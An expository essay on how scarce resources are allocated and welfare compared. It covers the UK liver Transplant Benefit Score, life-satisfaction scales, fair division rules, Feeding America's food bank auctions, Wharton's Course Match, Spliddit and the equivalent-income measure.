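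Britain used to offer each liver to a transplant center in the donor's region, and the center chose a patient by estimated need. In 2013 the agency in charge set up a working group to find a method that would minimize deaths on the waiting list and maximize survival from the day a patient joined it, according to NHS Blood and Transplant's *Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation* (2025). Allen, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*, simulated who would have received past livers if they had been allocated by need, by survival after transplant, or by benefit. Allocation by benefit led to the fewest deaths and the most years of life in the simulation, and it became the national rule for most adults in March 2018.

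### How the liver score works

The Transplant Benefit Score is a patient's predicted survival with the liver on offer minus their predicted survival without a transplant. A computer recalculates it for every eligible patient whenever a suitable donor's liver becomes available. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme* lists 21 recipient factors in the original version, such as age, blood test results and tumor size, and 7 donor factors. The current version uses 16 recipient factors and 6 donor factors.

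The score counts survival only up to five years, because the designers lacked longer-term data, according to PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025), a joint statement by seven patient groups. PSC Support represents people with primary sclerosing cholangitis, a liver disease that doctors typically diagnose when patients are in their twenties or thirties. Two more invented patients show why the cap matters to them:

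| Patient | Survival without a transplant | Survival with one | True gain | Counted gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rosa, 64 | A few days | 5 years | 5 years | 5 years |
| Tom, 26 | A few days | 40 years | 40 years | 5 years |
| Tom, if less ill | 3 years | 43 years | 40 years | 2 years |

In the first two rows, Rosa and Tom tie, although Tom would gain eight times as many years. In the last row, Rosa goes first, although Tom would still gain 40 years.

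There is a good argument for treating Rosa first in that last case, because Tom can wait and another liver may arrive. If he has a 90% chance of getting one in time, he loses 4 years of life on average when this liver goes to Rosa, and she gains 5. If his chance is only 80%, he loses 8. The true gain in the table therefore overstates what Tom loses by waiting, but the score doesn't estimate his chance of another liver either.

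Raising the cap would require predictions over several decades, which would be much less reliable. It would also make it harder for older patients to get a liver. Someone who adds up life-years will accept that, since each year counts equally whoever lives it. A prioritarian might go further and argue that Tom has the stronger claim even if both patients would gain the same number of years, because a person who dies at 26 has had much less life than one who dies at 64.

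### Why older patients score higher

In a 2024 study, researchers calculated benefit scores from the records of 1,808 patients assessed at Edinburgh's transplant unit. By three standard measures of liver disease, the older and younger patients were equally ill, but their benefit scores differed widely. The table gives medians, so the columns don't subtract exactly.

| Prediction | Aged 25 to 49 | Aged 60 or over |
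|---|---|---|
| Survival without a transplant | 861 days | 263 days |
| Survival with a transplant | 1,573 days | 1,599 days |
| Benefit score | 706 days | 1,317 days |

Five years is 1,826 days, so both groups' predicted survival with a transplant is close to the cap. Nearly all the difference in their scores comes from predicted survival without a transplant. In practice the benefit score separates these two groups by need, which it measures partly by age. NHS Blood and Transplant reported in 2020 that age helped to predict survival on the waiting list, but not after a transplant.

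Older patients may in fact die sooner than younger patients with the same blood results. But patients leave the waiting list when they get a liver, so the records used to predict survival without a transplant don't show how long those patients would have lived without one. If hospitals transplanted the sickest young patients quickly, the model could overestimate how long similar patients can wait. Researchers warned in 2024 that biases in waiting-list data and limited follow-up might make the predicted benefits inaccurate.

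### Fewer deaths and longer waits

Allen and colleagues found that deaths on the waiting list fell significantly in the scheme's first two years and that patients lived longer after joining the list. They concluded that the scheme had met its objectives. Allocation of livers also shifted from younger patients to older ones, and death rates on the list became similar across ages.

NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review*, a monitoring report from October 2025, gives results for adults who joined the non-emergency list in later years:

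| Joined the list in | Transplanted within a year | Died or became too ill within a year | Still listed after a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016/17 | 71% | 11% | 14% |
| 2018/19 | 74% | 6% | 16% |
| 2020/21 | 61% | 12% | 20% |
| 2023/24 | 61% | 8% | 26% |

The pandemic disrupted transplants in 2020/21. By 2023/24, fewer patients were dying or becoming too ill for a transplant than before the scheme, even though fewer were getting a liver within a year. One would expect this if livers were going to the patients least able to wait. But the score may not be the only cause, because the scheme also replaced regional offers with national ones, and survival on the waiting list had been improving for most liver diseases before the scheme began. The monitoring report found no significant change in survival one year after a transplant.

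Some of this improvement came from making younger patients wait longer. Before the scheme, patients aged 26 to 39 waited 172 days on average, about 40 days longer than those over 60, according to TechInformed's summary of a BBC report. The summary gives the later gap as 156 days in one place and over 200 in another. Nigel Heaton, a transplant surgeon, told the BBC that his younger patients don't die immediately but deteriorate while they wait, which makes a successful transplant less likely.

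### Cancer patients and changes to the score

The scheme uses separate equations for patients with and without liver cancer. By late 2019, the committee monitoring it was concerned about how many offers cancer patients were getting. In a 2023 letter to *The Lancet*, *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme*, Attia, Rowe and Harrison called for more transparency about the score.

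Using separate equations for patients with and without cancer can easily produce implausible results. People with cancer may join the transplant list because of a tumor while their livers still work fairly well, so a model fitted to their records can predict long survival. The score can then predict that a patient with liver disease would live longer if they also had cancer. Someone reading a single patient's score probably wouldn't notice the problem, but anyone able to change one entry and recalculate could find it quickly.

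The equations were hard to update. The first version used records from 2006 to 2012. When statisticians tried newer data in 2020, doctors and others on the working group thought the results looked right for cancer patients but not for the rest. The statisticians suspected that a fall in deaths on the list had changed the predictions. Any score based on survival without treatment can have this problem, because when a service gets better at saving the sickest patients, its new data can make their condition look less dangerous.

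The agency updated the estimates in October 2022. In May 2023, after discussions with its advisers, it stopped counting whether a patient without cancer was in hospital, although that factor was statistically significant. Hospitals decide whom to admit, so they could have influenced this factor more easily than they could a blood test result.

### What patients asked for

In 2025 the patient groups asked the agency to explain the score clearly, reconsider the weight on age, count more than five years of survival and include quality of life. One patient who waited over three years wrote that by the second year they could only nap on the sofa. The score gives two patients with equal life expectancy the same credit for survival without a transplant, even if one can work and the other can't get dressed.

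The scheme already makes an exception for some patients whose symptoms are much worse than their risk of death suggests, such as people whose itching prevents them from sleeping. They have a separate list ordered by waiting time. When a liver reaches the stage for ordinary adult patients, the computer randomly picks this list 10% of the time and the main list 90% of the time. The agency based these figures on the two groups' shares of new patients, so it did not have to decide how many nights of sleep are worth a year of life.

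Doctors also have more discretion over livers from donors whose hearts have stopped, which account for about a quarter of transplants under the scheme. These go to transplant centers instead of named patients, and most centers choose the patient with the greatest need. Britain therefore allocates some livers by need and others by predicted benefit. PSC Support's *NLOS*, a response to a draft review of the scheme, calls this arrangement a lifeline for some patients who wait a long time under the national score.

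The draft review recommended a score based on need that would include quality of life and no longer use age as an unadjusted factor. It also proposed an appeals process and a tool for calculating scores. A score based on need could give a liver to someone like Idris, who would gain little from it. Britain limits that risk by normally allowing patients to join the list only if they have a better than even chance of surviving five years after a transplant.

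Manas (2025), in *Medical Director Bulletin*, reported that the review was complete and that Ian Rowe, who co-wrote the letter in *The Lancet*, would help lead the changes. The agency's statisticians were then examining the effects the recommendations would have, according to NHS Blood and Transplant's *Summary from Statistics and Clinical Research*. The agency announced a change to heart allocation in December 2026. Children will get higher priority for suitable adult hearts, after doctors and families complained that children waited five times longer than adults, according to The News International's *NHS prioritises children for heart transplants after policy backlash* (2026).

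Including quality of life can put disabled patients at a disadvantage. Health economists often multiply each year of life by a quality score between 0 and 1. If Ben scores 0.5 because of a disability and Ana scores 1, a transplant that gives each of them five more years counts as 2.5 years for Ben and 5 for Ana. Few patients who want their suffering to count would want that result. An agency could count relief from symptoms separately and give every year of survival the same value, but it would then value a year in severe pain as highly as a year in good health.

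### Satisfaction from 0 to 10

Asking people how satisfied they are with their lives avoids having to decide how much weight to give pain, mobility or company. British surveys ask people to answer from 0, "not at all", to 10, "completely". In guidance published in 2021, HM Treasury valued a one-point rise for one person for one year at about £13,000 in 2019 prices. The same figure applies whether the person moves from 2 to 3 or from 8 to 9, so using it requires a unit comparison, which treats one point as the same change in welfare for everyone who answers.

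People's reports of their own satisfaction carry information. *Objective Confirmation of Subjective Measures of Human Well-Being* (Oswald and Wu, 2010) compared the reported life satisfaction of about 1.3 million Americans with a separate ranking of US states based on factors such as climate, commuting and crime. People tended to be more satisfied in the states that ranked higher. *The scientific value of numerical measures of human feelings* (Kaiser and Oswald, 2022) used records of about 700,000 people in Germany, Britain and Australia. People who gave lower scores to their job, partner or neighborhood were more likely to leave later, and the relationship was roughly linear.

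A straight line is useful evidence because the answers alone don't show that every step on the scale is the same size. Suppose two clients both answer 6, while another two answer 3 and 8. The first pair has the higher average answer, 6 against 5.5. But if welfare rises with the square of the answer, the second pair has the higher average welfare, 36.5 against 36. Bond and Lang (2019), in *The Sad Truth about Happiness Scales*, argue that this problem undermines many published comparisons between groups. Kaiser and Oswald's results make a very uneven scale less likely, if people's decisions to leave respond evenly to how they feel.

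### When people use the scale differently

Even if the steps on each person's scale are equal, one person's 6 may describe the same satisfaction as another's 4. Researchers can check for this by asking everyone to rate the same thing. King and colleagues (2004), in *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research*, asked people in China and Mexico how much say they had in government. The Chinese respondents reported more say than the Mexicans. Respondents also rated invented characters with different amounts of influence. When the researchers ranked each person's answer against that person's ratings of the characters, the order of the two countries reversed.

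The same method could help an agency compare Ana and Ben. Both could read descriptions of a hard life and a comfortable one, and then rate their own lives.

| Rating | Ana | Ben | Ben on Ana's scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard life | 2 | 5 | 2 |
| Comfortable life | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Own life now | 5 | 6 | 4 |
| Own life with more care | 6.5 | 7 | 6 |

Ben uses three points for a difference that Ana spreads over six, so each of his points is worth two of hers. Before the correction, he seems better off than Ana and seems to gain less from more care. Afterward, he is worse off and gains more, because the correction changes how both their levels and their units compare.

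The correction works only if Ana and Ben agree about how good the described lives are. If the hard life involves using a wheelchair, Ben may rate it at 5 because he knows from experience that it is better than Ana imagines. The correction would then wrongly lower his own score, as if his rating came from a habit of giving high numbers.

Benjamin, Cooper, Heffetz, Kimball and Zhou (2023) reduce this risk by using calibration questions that have the same objective answer for everybody. For example, they ask how dark a picture is, which doesn't depend on anyone's view of a good life. In *Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being*, they surveyed about 3,350 online workers and found substantial differences in how people used the scales. These differences were related to demographics, so they don't average out when researchers compare groups. Correcting for habits that affect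 a person's answers to many different questions changed some standard findings about well-being but not others. The method seems worth using, but a person who rates pictures like everyone else might still use the numbers differently when rating their own life.

### When people expect little

Sen also objected that people in lasting hardship often learn to want less and to take pleasure in what little they have. In *Commodities and Capabilities* (1985) he discussed a health survey taken near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine. In the survey, 48.5% of widowers said they were ill or in indifferent health, compared with 2.5% of widows. Widows there were badly deprived, and Sen did not think their answers showed that they were healthier. An allocator that relied on such answers would have sent nearly all the help to the widowers.

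Calibration can solve only part of this problem. Suppose Ben rates his life satisfaction at 4 after his friends stop visiting and at 7 two years later, even though nobody has come back. If he also rates the same descriptions of lives three points higher than before, he has probably changed how he uses the scale. If those ratings haven't changed, he may feel better, but on an objective-list theory his lack of friendship still lowers his welfare.

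People who become disabled often recover some of their earlier satisfaction. In *Does Happiness Adapt?*, Oswald and Powdthavee (2008) used British surveys that followed the same people over time, and estimated that people regained about 30% to 50% of the satisfaction they had lost, depending on how severe the disability was. Many disabled people reasonably object when others assume that their lives must be worse than they say, so it would be a mistake to dismiss all of this recovery as lowered expectations. A home care agency can avoid part of the dispute by checking whether Ben can wash, dress and leave the house when he wants to, whatever his satisfaction score.

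Clients can also understate their satisfaction to get more hours, and a blood test can't check their answers. The problem is smaller in a general survey, where the answers don't affect what any respondent receives. Researchers have used surveys of this kind to estimate the public's aversion to inequality, and economists have used them to try to infer people's preferences from their satisfaction. An agency could use one to estimate how much an extra hour of care raises satisfaction for people in Ben's situation, and apply that average to him without asking him for a score. He would gain nothing by lying, but the agency wouldn't know if an hour helped him more than it helped most people like him.

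## Fair division without comparing welfare

An agency that can't rely on its clients' satisfaction scores can ask them which share of the available help they would rather have, which is an easier question. Ana and Ben can each judge both shares by their own standards. Fair division theory bases its rules on these judgements, so nobody has to decide whether Ana gets more from her share than Ben gets from his.

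### Therapy hours and transport vouchers

Suppose the agency has 10 hours of therapy and 10 transport vouchers to divide. Ana values an hour of therapy at 3 and a voucher at 1, while Ben values each at 1. These numbers measure only the trades each person would accept. Ana would give up at most three vouchers for an hour of therapy, and Ben would give up at most one.

A division among n people is proportional if each of them thinks their own share is worth at least 1/n of the whole. If Ana values the whole at 40 and Ben values it at 20, she needs a share worth at least 20 to her and he needs one worth at least 10 to him. A division is envy-free if nobody prefers another person's share to their own. When each person's value for a share is the sum of their values for its parts, the two conditions are equivalent for two people. With three or more, envy-freeness is stricter, because Ana could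 value her own share at a third of the whole and Ben's at half. Researchers have also used envy-freeness to test language models.

Giving each of them 5 hours and 5 vouchers is envy-free but wasteful. If Ana swapped her vouchers for Ben's therapy, she would gain 10 and he would lose nothing. A division is efficient if no other division would make somebody better off and nobody worse off. The divisions that are both efficient and envy-free give Ana between 6⅔ and 10 hours of therapy, and Ben the remaining hours and all the vouchers.

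A market is one way to choose among them. In a competitive equilibrium from equal incomes, everyone gets the same budget of tokens, and prices are set so that people's purchases exactly use up the supply. If Ana and Ben have 100 tokens each and everything costs 10, Ana buys all the therapy and Ben can buy all the vouchers. Neither envies the other, because each could have bought the other's share. When goods are divisible and people like mixtures at least as much as extremes, such prices always exist and the result is efficient. Maximizing the Nash product gives the same division here, as it always does when people's values add up in this way.

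In 1978, the economists Elisha Pazner and David Schmeidler proposed another condition, called egalitarian equivalence. A division meets it if there is a single reference bundle that everyone finds exactly as good as their own share. Suppose the reference bundle must contain equal numbers of hours and vouchers. The efficient division then gives Ana 8 hours of therapy, and Ben 2 hours and all 10 vouchers. Ana values her share at 24 and Ben values his at 12, the same values they would place on 6 hours and 6 vouchers. The agency couldn't give both of them that bundle, because it would need 12 hours and 12 vouchers.

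| Division | Ana | Ben | Value to Ana, to Ben |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal split | 5 hours, 5 vouchers | 5 hours, 5 vouchers | 20, 10 |
| Equal budgets, or Nash product | 10 hours | 10 vouchers | 30, 10 |
| Egalitarian-equivalent, equal numbers of both | 8 hours | 2 hours, 10 vouchers | 24, 12 |
| Egalitarian-equivalent, vouchers only | 5 hours | 5 hours, 10 vouchers | 15, 15 |

Tripling Ben's numbers changes none of these divisions, because he would still trade one voucher for one hour. Under the utilitarian sum, quadrupling his numbers would give him everything. The Nash product's division also stays the same when a person's numbers are rescaled, but other changes to the numbers can alter it, even if they preserve the person's ranking of shares. If we squared the value of every share to Ben, for example, the Nash product would give Ana only 6⅔ hours. The market and egalitarian-equivalent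 divisions wouldn't change, because they depend only on rankings. Egalitarian equivalence avoids Arrow's theorem by violating his independence condition, since it also uses people's rankings of bundles that nobody will receive.

The last row of the table shows how much the result depends on the reference bundle. If the bundle contains only vouchers, Ana and Ben each find their share as good as 15 vouchers, but Ben gets as much therapy as Ana and all the vouchers too, so she would prefer his share. If it contains only therapy, the result is the same as in the market. Measures of well-being built on reference bundles require the same choice of bundle.

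### When no division is fair enough

If there is only one hoist and both Ana and Ben want it, the agency can avoid envy only by leaving it in the storeroom. Theorists therefore often settle for envy-freeness up to one item, which allows Ben to envy Ana as long as removing some single item from her share would end his envy. Such a division always exists when each person values a share at the sum of what they think its items are worth, and people can reach one by taking turns to pick. If Ana picks first, removing her first item ends any envy Ben has, because he chose each of his items before she chose her next one.

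This works well for dividing a houseful of furniture, but it is almost no help in deciding which of two patients should get a donated liver, because either choice satisfies the condition.

Differences in talent cause another problem, which Pazner and Schmeidler pointed out in 1974. Suppose Ana and Ben each have 10 hours to spend cooking or resting. Ana can cook a meal in an hour, while Ben needs all 10. An hour's rest is worth 1 to either of them, and a meal is worth 1.1 to Ana and 2 to Ben. Unless Ben cooks but gets no meals, efficiency requires Ana to cook the whole time while he rests, which leaves 10 meals to share. Ana then envies Ben unless she gets at least 9.1 more meals than he does, but Ben envies Ana if she gets over 5 more, so no split of the meals prevents envy.

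An efficient egalitarian-equivalent division still exists. Ana could have 7.5 meals and Ben 2.5, because Ben finds 2.5 meals and a day's rest as good as 7.5 meals and no rest. But Ana would envy Ben. With three or more people, there may be no efficient division that is both envy-free and egalitarian-equivalent, even if nobody has to produce anything.

Fairness can also reduce total welfare. The price of fairness is the highest total any division can reach, divided by the highest total a fair division can reach. Suppose 100 clients share ten services of equal size. Ninety clients value all ten services equally, and the other ten each want only one service, a different one for each. Everyone's values are rescaled so that the ten services together are worth 100 to each person. Giving the ten clients their favorite services in full produces a total of 1,000 and leaves ninety people with nothing.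 The best proportional division produces 190, so the price is about 5.3. In the worst case, the price grows roughly with the square root of the number of people. But adding up rescaled values assumes that they are comparable across people, so someone who refuses to compare welfare has no reason to accept that the proportional division loses 810 units.

### Equal claims

If the agency has only the 100 hours of home care to divide and wastes none, all of these conditions give Ana and Ben 50 hours each. Anyone with fewer would have less than half and would envy the other. Equal budgets buy equal hours, and if the reference bundle consists of hours, each of them must get that number. Ben's disability doesn't affect the division, as with any rule that uses only rankings.

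This is a serious moral objection to using fair division for care. The conditions avoid comparing welfare only by assuming, as an equal split does, that Ana and Ben have equal claims to the hours. That comparison of claims is much easier to defend for two heirs whose mother left them everything jointly than for a service that exists because some people need more help than others.

The theory can handle unequal claims. If Ben gets four times as many tokens as Ana, he buys 80 of the 100 hours, the same number he would get if the hours were divided to equalize welfare. But somebody has to justify giving him four times as many tokens, and the natural justification is that he needs more hours to live as well as she does. An agency could appeal to a statute or an insurance contract instead, but whoever wrote that document probably had needs in mind too.

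People can also gain by misreporting. If Ben falsely claims that an hour of therapy is worth two vouchers to him, the market with equal budgets gives him 2.5 hours and all the vouchers, instead of only the vouchers. Under the egalitarian-equivalent rule with equal numbers of both goods, the same lie raises his therapy from 2 hours to about 2.9.

### Food banks that bid for food

Feeding America, a charity that distributes donated food to more than 200 regional food banks in the United States, has used a market with artificial money since 2005. Before that, it offered each load to the food bank furthest below a target based on local poverty and population. The old system counted a pound of potato chips the same as a pound of frozen chicken. A food bank that refused a load still lost its turn. Idaho's food bank was offered potatoes when it already had a warehouse full of them.

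The economist Canice Prendergast helped design the replacement, the Choice System. *The Allocation of Food to Food Banks* (Prendergast, 2015) explains that food banks now bid for loads with a currency called shares, and that needier areas get more of them. Twice a day, food banks submit sealed bids, and the highest bidder for each load pays what it bid. At midnight, Feeding America redistributes the spent shares to all the food banks according to need, so if Los Angeles spends a lot of shares on a truckload of chicken, the others can bid more the next day. Food banks can also earn shares by taking unwanted loads, for which they bid negative amounts. Smaller food banks can borrow shares or bid jointly, and a committee can raise a food bank's measured need by up to 50% if the formula has missed something, such as a factory closing.

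The bids showed that pounds had been a poor measure of value. A later draft, Prendergast (2016), estimated that food banks would trade 116 pounds of fresh produce for one pound of pasta. The published version, Prendergast (2022), estimated that reallocating the food had raised its value by 21%, or $115 million a year. Small food banks obtained 72% more pounds per client than large ones, with little loss of nutrition, although some directors had feared that a market would favor the stronger food banks.

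In *Choice by Design*, Altmann used bids from 2014 to 2017 to simulate what would have happened under the old system. The Choice System increased welfare by the same amount as a 32.7% increase in food would have, and on average 87.9% of food banks were better off. About half the gain came from offering many loads at once, which let food banks see what else was available before committing. These figures measure what food banks want, as revealed by their bids, and don't directly measure any reduction in people's hunger.

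Feeding America still compares needs when it sets the food banks' budgets. Prendergast's 2016 draft shows that the system can distribute food efficiently if every food bank gets the same number of shares per client and none is big enough to affect prices. This treats clients as having equal claims, but someone still has to estimate how many clients each area has and adjust for poverty. The food banks then use their shares to choose between foods such as pasta and potatoes, a choice Feeding America could not judge for them.

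A food bank can't get more of everything by exaggerating, because it can't spend the same shares on two loads. It can still gain by bidding less than a load is worth to it. If a load is worth 5,000 shares to the food bank and it expects its rivals to stop at 3,000, it should bid a little over 3,000. Some of the designers wanted the winner to pay the second-highest bid, which reduces the incentive to underbid, but the group decided that "you pay what you bid" was easier to understand.

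Marketplace's *How Feeding America's "Choice System" facilitates equitable food distribution* (2025) reported that the auctions were still running twice a day in November 2025. In one day's auctions, a Missouri food bank won a truckload of snacks for 3,000 shares but lost a load of baby formula, which went for 40,000, to a bidder in New York. That bidder spent more on formula that day than the Missouri food bank had in its account. The Missouri food bank's director of operations told KBIA, in *How Feeding America uses auctions to distribute donations to food banks* (2025), that he gets only a few more shares each day, so if he spent them all at once he couldn't bid on other food for a while.

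### Course places at Wharton

Wharton, the University of Pennsylvania's business school, uses a market with nearly equal budgets to allocate course seats. The budgets can't be exactly equal, because seats are indivisible. Suppose two students have 5,000 tokens each and both want the last seat on a course. At a price of 5,000 tokens or less, both try to buy it, and at any higher price neither can. If one of them has 5,001 tokens, only she can buy the seat at a price of 5,001. The economist Eric Budish proved in 2011 that with slightly unequal budgets, there are always prices at which demand comes close to matching the number of seats. A student may still envy the timetable of another with a nearly equal budget, but removing one course from that timetable would be enough to end the envy.

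Budish, Cachon and colleagues (2017) describe in *Course Match* how Wharton put this into practice. Students rate courses, and can also say that two courses are worth more or less to them together than separately. The computer looks for suitable prices and then buys each student the best timetable they can afford. Wharton tells students on its *Course Match* page that a course rated 100 is ten times as preferable as one rated 10. Because ratings are relative, nobody gains by multiplying all their ratings by the same number.

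Computer scientists believe no fast method can find the prices in every case, and the original system solved billions of small optimization problems in each run. Finding the prices has since become much easier in practice. Budish, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Practical algorithms and experimentally validated incentives for equilibrium-based fair division (A-CEEI)*, solved their largest real cases in under an hour on a laptop. Their method also filled the courses exactly every time they tried it, although theory doesn't guarantee that.

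Wharton students rated Course Match more highly than the auction it replaced. In 2013, the auction's last year, 28% gave it one of the top two scores out of seven for fairness, and in 2014, 65% gave Course Match one of those scores. The share who rated their satisfaction with their own schedules that highly rose from 45% to 64%. Among second-year students, the share with none of the 20 most expensive courses fell from 32% to 13% from one fall to the next. The designers ran this comparison themselves, and the auction's ratings had been falling before they replaced it. Still, 53% rated course registration highly in 2014, compared with 43% under the auction in 2010.

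The auction had rewarded students for guessing how popular a course would be. A student who expected a course to be unpopular did best to bid almost nothing for it, but lost the seat if the guess was wrong. Course Match buys courses for students only after the prices are set, and the 2017 paper describes it as "strategy-proof". This is only approximately true, and only in very large markets, where one student can't affect the prices.

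Budish, Gao and colleagues had a program search students' real reports for lies that would get a student a better timetable under their new method. It found few or none at two schools, but at a third it found a simple one that the researchers had missed for over a year. The method adjusts budgets slightly to fill the courses, but it mustn't leave a student envying anyone who ranks below her in a random order. A student could exploit this by giving a low rating to an undersubscribed course that she wanted and would get anyway. Her timetable then looked worse than it was, so she appeared to envy others. The researchers now count free courses as available to everyone when they check for envy, which removed most of the useful lies. A variant of the method is in commercial use, and two of the researchers are founding directors of the company that sells it.

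Rating courses accurately is a lot of work. *Deploying Fair and Efficient Course Allocation Mechanisms* (2025) criticizes Course Match for this burden, and *Machine Learning-Powered Course Allocation* (2022) proposes asking students to choose between pairs of timetables so that a model can correct mistakes in their ratings.

Wharton used Course Match again for fall 2026, giving each student 5,000 tokens, plus 500 for completing a survey (*Fall 2026 Course Match Newsletter*, 2026). When the system began, second-year students also got larger budgets than first-years. Kornbluth and Kushnir (2024), in *Undergraduate Course Allocation*, extend the method to colleges that give certain groups priority for certain courses. These are all decisions about who is entitled to what. A preference for students nearing graduation is easy to defend, but it is odd to give students 9% fewer tokens than their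 classmates for skipping a survey.

### Spliddit

Spliddit is a free website that divides rent, belongings, chores and credit for joint work. It opened in 2014 and had over 60,000 users by 2017, according to *Almost Envy-Freeness with General Valuations* (2017). When a group divides belongings, each person spreads 1,000 points over the items, and the site finds an efficient division that is envy-free up to one item. The fixed total stops people from inflating all their values at once, but someone who can guess the others' values may still gain by shifting points between items.

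Fair division is often easier in practice than the theory suggests. *Efficient Fair Division with Minimal Sharing* (2019) examined 391 divisions that users had set up. About half of the two-person divisions had an efficient and proportional solution that split no items.

Rent is even easier to divide, because money can make up for a worse room. *Multi-Apartment Rent Division* (2024) notes that envy-free rents always exist if a dollar is worth the same to a person whichever room they get. Suppose Ana and Ben rent a flat for $1,000 a month. Ana values the large room at $700 and the small one at $300, while Ben values them at $600 and $400. Ana should take the large room, and if her rent is between $600 and $700, neither will prefer the other's room at the other's rent.

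Most people would care where in that range the rent ended up. Gal, Mash and colleagues, in *Which Is the Fairest (Rent Division) of Them All?*, argue that envy-freeness alone doesn't guarantee results people find acceptable, so they add a criterion of social justice to choose among the envy-free rents. One such criterion makes the smallest gain as large as possible. Here it sets Ana's rent at $650, so each of them pays $50 less than they think their room is worth. This seems a sensible compromise, but it treats $50 as the same gain for both, even if one is much poorer.

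The site went offline in 2022. Its co-founder, the computer scientist Ariel Procaccia, later announced that it was working again, and *Fair Division Among Couples and Small Groups* (2025) used its data up to June 2025. The site's tool for sharing credit has the strongest protection against lying. Each team member reports how much the others contributed, and nobody's report affects their own share, as *Mathematical Foundations for Social Computing* (2020) explains. Nobody can therefore gain by understating a colleague's work, although two friends could still agree to overstate each other's.

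## Equivalent income

The rule that gives two flatmates the same $50 gain ignores everything else about them, including whether one is poor or ill. To take such things into account, an allocator needs a single measure of how well off each person is. Equivalent income measures this in money, weighing health and other parts of life by each person's own preferences. It is the income at which a person would find life with everything else at a reference level exactly as good as their present situation. If y is their income and WTP is the most they would pay to have everything else at the reference level, their equivalent income is y* = y − WTP.

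Ann and Bob have the same illness. Ann earns 2,000 euros a month and would give up 900 of them for full health. Bob earns 1,500 and would give up 200.

| | Ann | Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 2,000 | 1,500 |
| Would pay for full health | 900 | 200 |
| Equivalent income if the reference is full health | 1,100 | 1,300 |
| Equivalent income if the reference is their present health | 2,000 | 1,500 |

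If full health is the reference, Bob is better off than Ann, although he is poorer, because he minds the illness much less. If their present health is the reference, neither has to pay anything to reach it, so Ann is better off because she is richer.

Under equivalent income, the more Ann would pay to be healthy, the worse off she is and the stronger her claim to help. An allocator that gives care to the highest bidder uses willingness to pay in the opposite way.

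The same method works with hours of care in place of income. Suppose that without his disability Ben would get as much from each hour as Ana does. Then 50 hours with the disability are as good for him as 12.5 hours without it, and his equivalent hours are a quarter of his actual hours. Making the two clients' equivalent hours equal gives Ana 20 hours and Ben 80, which also makes their welfare equal. But an agency that maximized total equivalent hours would give Ana all 100, because each hour adds 1 equivalent hour for her and only 0.25 for him.

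### When people agree about what matters

Decancq, Fleurbaey and Schokkaert (2013), in *Inequality, income, and well-being*, defend equivalent income with what they call the same-preference principle. Under this principle, if two people with the same preferences about how to live both prefer the first person's life to the second's, the first person is better off. If both find the two lives equally good, they are equally well off. Equivalent income satisfies this principle because a life that both people prefer has a higher equivalent income for both.

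Satisfaction scores can conflict with people's shared preferences about which life is better. In an example from Decancq and colleagues, two people do the same job. One grew up poor, has little education and is pleased to have found work. The other has rich parents and a degree, and is dissatisfied because he expected something better. An agency that equalized satisfaction would move money from the first to the second, even if both would rather have the graduate's life.

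Sen objected that two people with the same preferences and the same situation have the same equivalent income even if one is ecstatic and the other miserable. Fleurbaey (2008), in *Willingness-to-pay and the equivalence approach*, replies that the measure can include mood. If Ann would pay 300 euros a month to be in normal spirits, her equivalent income falls by 300. This helps in many cases, but someone with severe depression may not want anything enough to pay for it, and the measure would then miss how badly off they are.

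Some people will also find it hard to accept that Ann is worse off than Bob when she has more money and the same health, because it seems obvious that someone with more of one good thing, and no less of anything else, is better off. But Ann finds her life exactly as good as full health on 1,100 euros, and Bob finds his exactly as good as full health on 1,300. The rule therefore makes Ann better off when applied to their actual lives, and Bob better off when applied to the healthy lives they consider equally good. Anyone who respects both people's judgements has to give up the rule in some cases. Fleurbaey keeps it for people who are at the reference level in everything but income, and uses people's own preferences to compare everyone else.

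### Half of Arrow's condition

The economist Paul Samuelson introduced an early version of the measure, money-metric utility, in 1974. It covers only consumption, and the reference is a set of prices. If food costs more in Ann's town than in Bob's, each person's money-metric utility is the income that would leave them as well off at the reference prices as they are at their local prices. Economists largely abandoned the idea after critics attacked it in the 1980s, but it reappeared in fair division theory, where egalitarian equivalence compares people's shares in much the same way.

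Arrow's theorem does not rule out these measures, even though they use only people's own rankings, because they drop part of his independence condition. Decancq and colleagues explain that this condition has two parts. The first limits a rule to individual rankings, with no comparison of utilities between people. The second requires the order of any two options to depend only on how people rank those two. Equivalent income keeps the first part and drops the second, whereas Sen and others who introduced comparable utilities dropped the first.

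Suppose an agency can either treat Ann's illness or raise Bob's income. To choose between these plans, it has to know how Ann and Bob rank their lives under each plan against lives in full health on various incomes, even if neither plan offers such lives. Fleurbaey thinks it natural to use this information and doesn't find the second part of Arrow's condition compelling. Range normalization also uses options that nobody will receive, but its scores can all change when the agency adds an option to its list. Equivalent incomes don't depend on the list, because the reference stays the same.

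### Choosing the reference

Critics called the choice of reference arbitrary because changing it can reverse the order of Ann and Bob. Fleurbaey answers that a reference level is a good one if income alone would show who was worse off when everyone was at that level, whatever their preferences. Full health passes this test, since few people would say that a healthy person on 1,100 euros is better off than a healthy person on 1,300 because she cares more about being healthy. Ann and Bob's present health fails it, because comparing them by income ignores that Ann suffers more from the illness.

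This is a convincing answer for health, where most people agree about what a normal level is. It works less well elsewhere:

- **Work.** Some people love their jobs and others want as few hours as possible, so no number of hours is normal for everyone. Decancq and colleagues suggest a personal reference for each worker.
- **Prices.** Fleurbaey would normally choose reference prices close to actual ones. But if meat is a cheap source of protein, he would consider a reference at which vegetarian food costs no more, so that committed vegetarians count as worse off.
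- **Social life.** Someone who wants two close friends may not pay anything for a reference level of ten. Da Costa, Decancq and colleagues (2024), in *Preference elicitation methods and equivalent income*, point out that a survey using that level would understate what the person would pay for the social life they do want.

A higher reference gives more priority to people who lack something and care a lot about it. Fleurbaey admits that the theory of how to choose references is far from complete. An agency would have to publish and defend each reference, as it would the weights in any other index.

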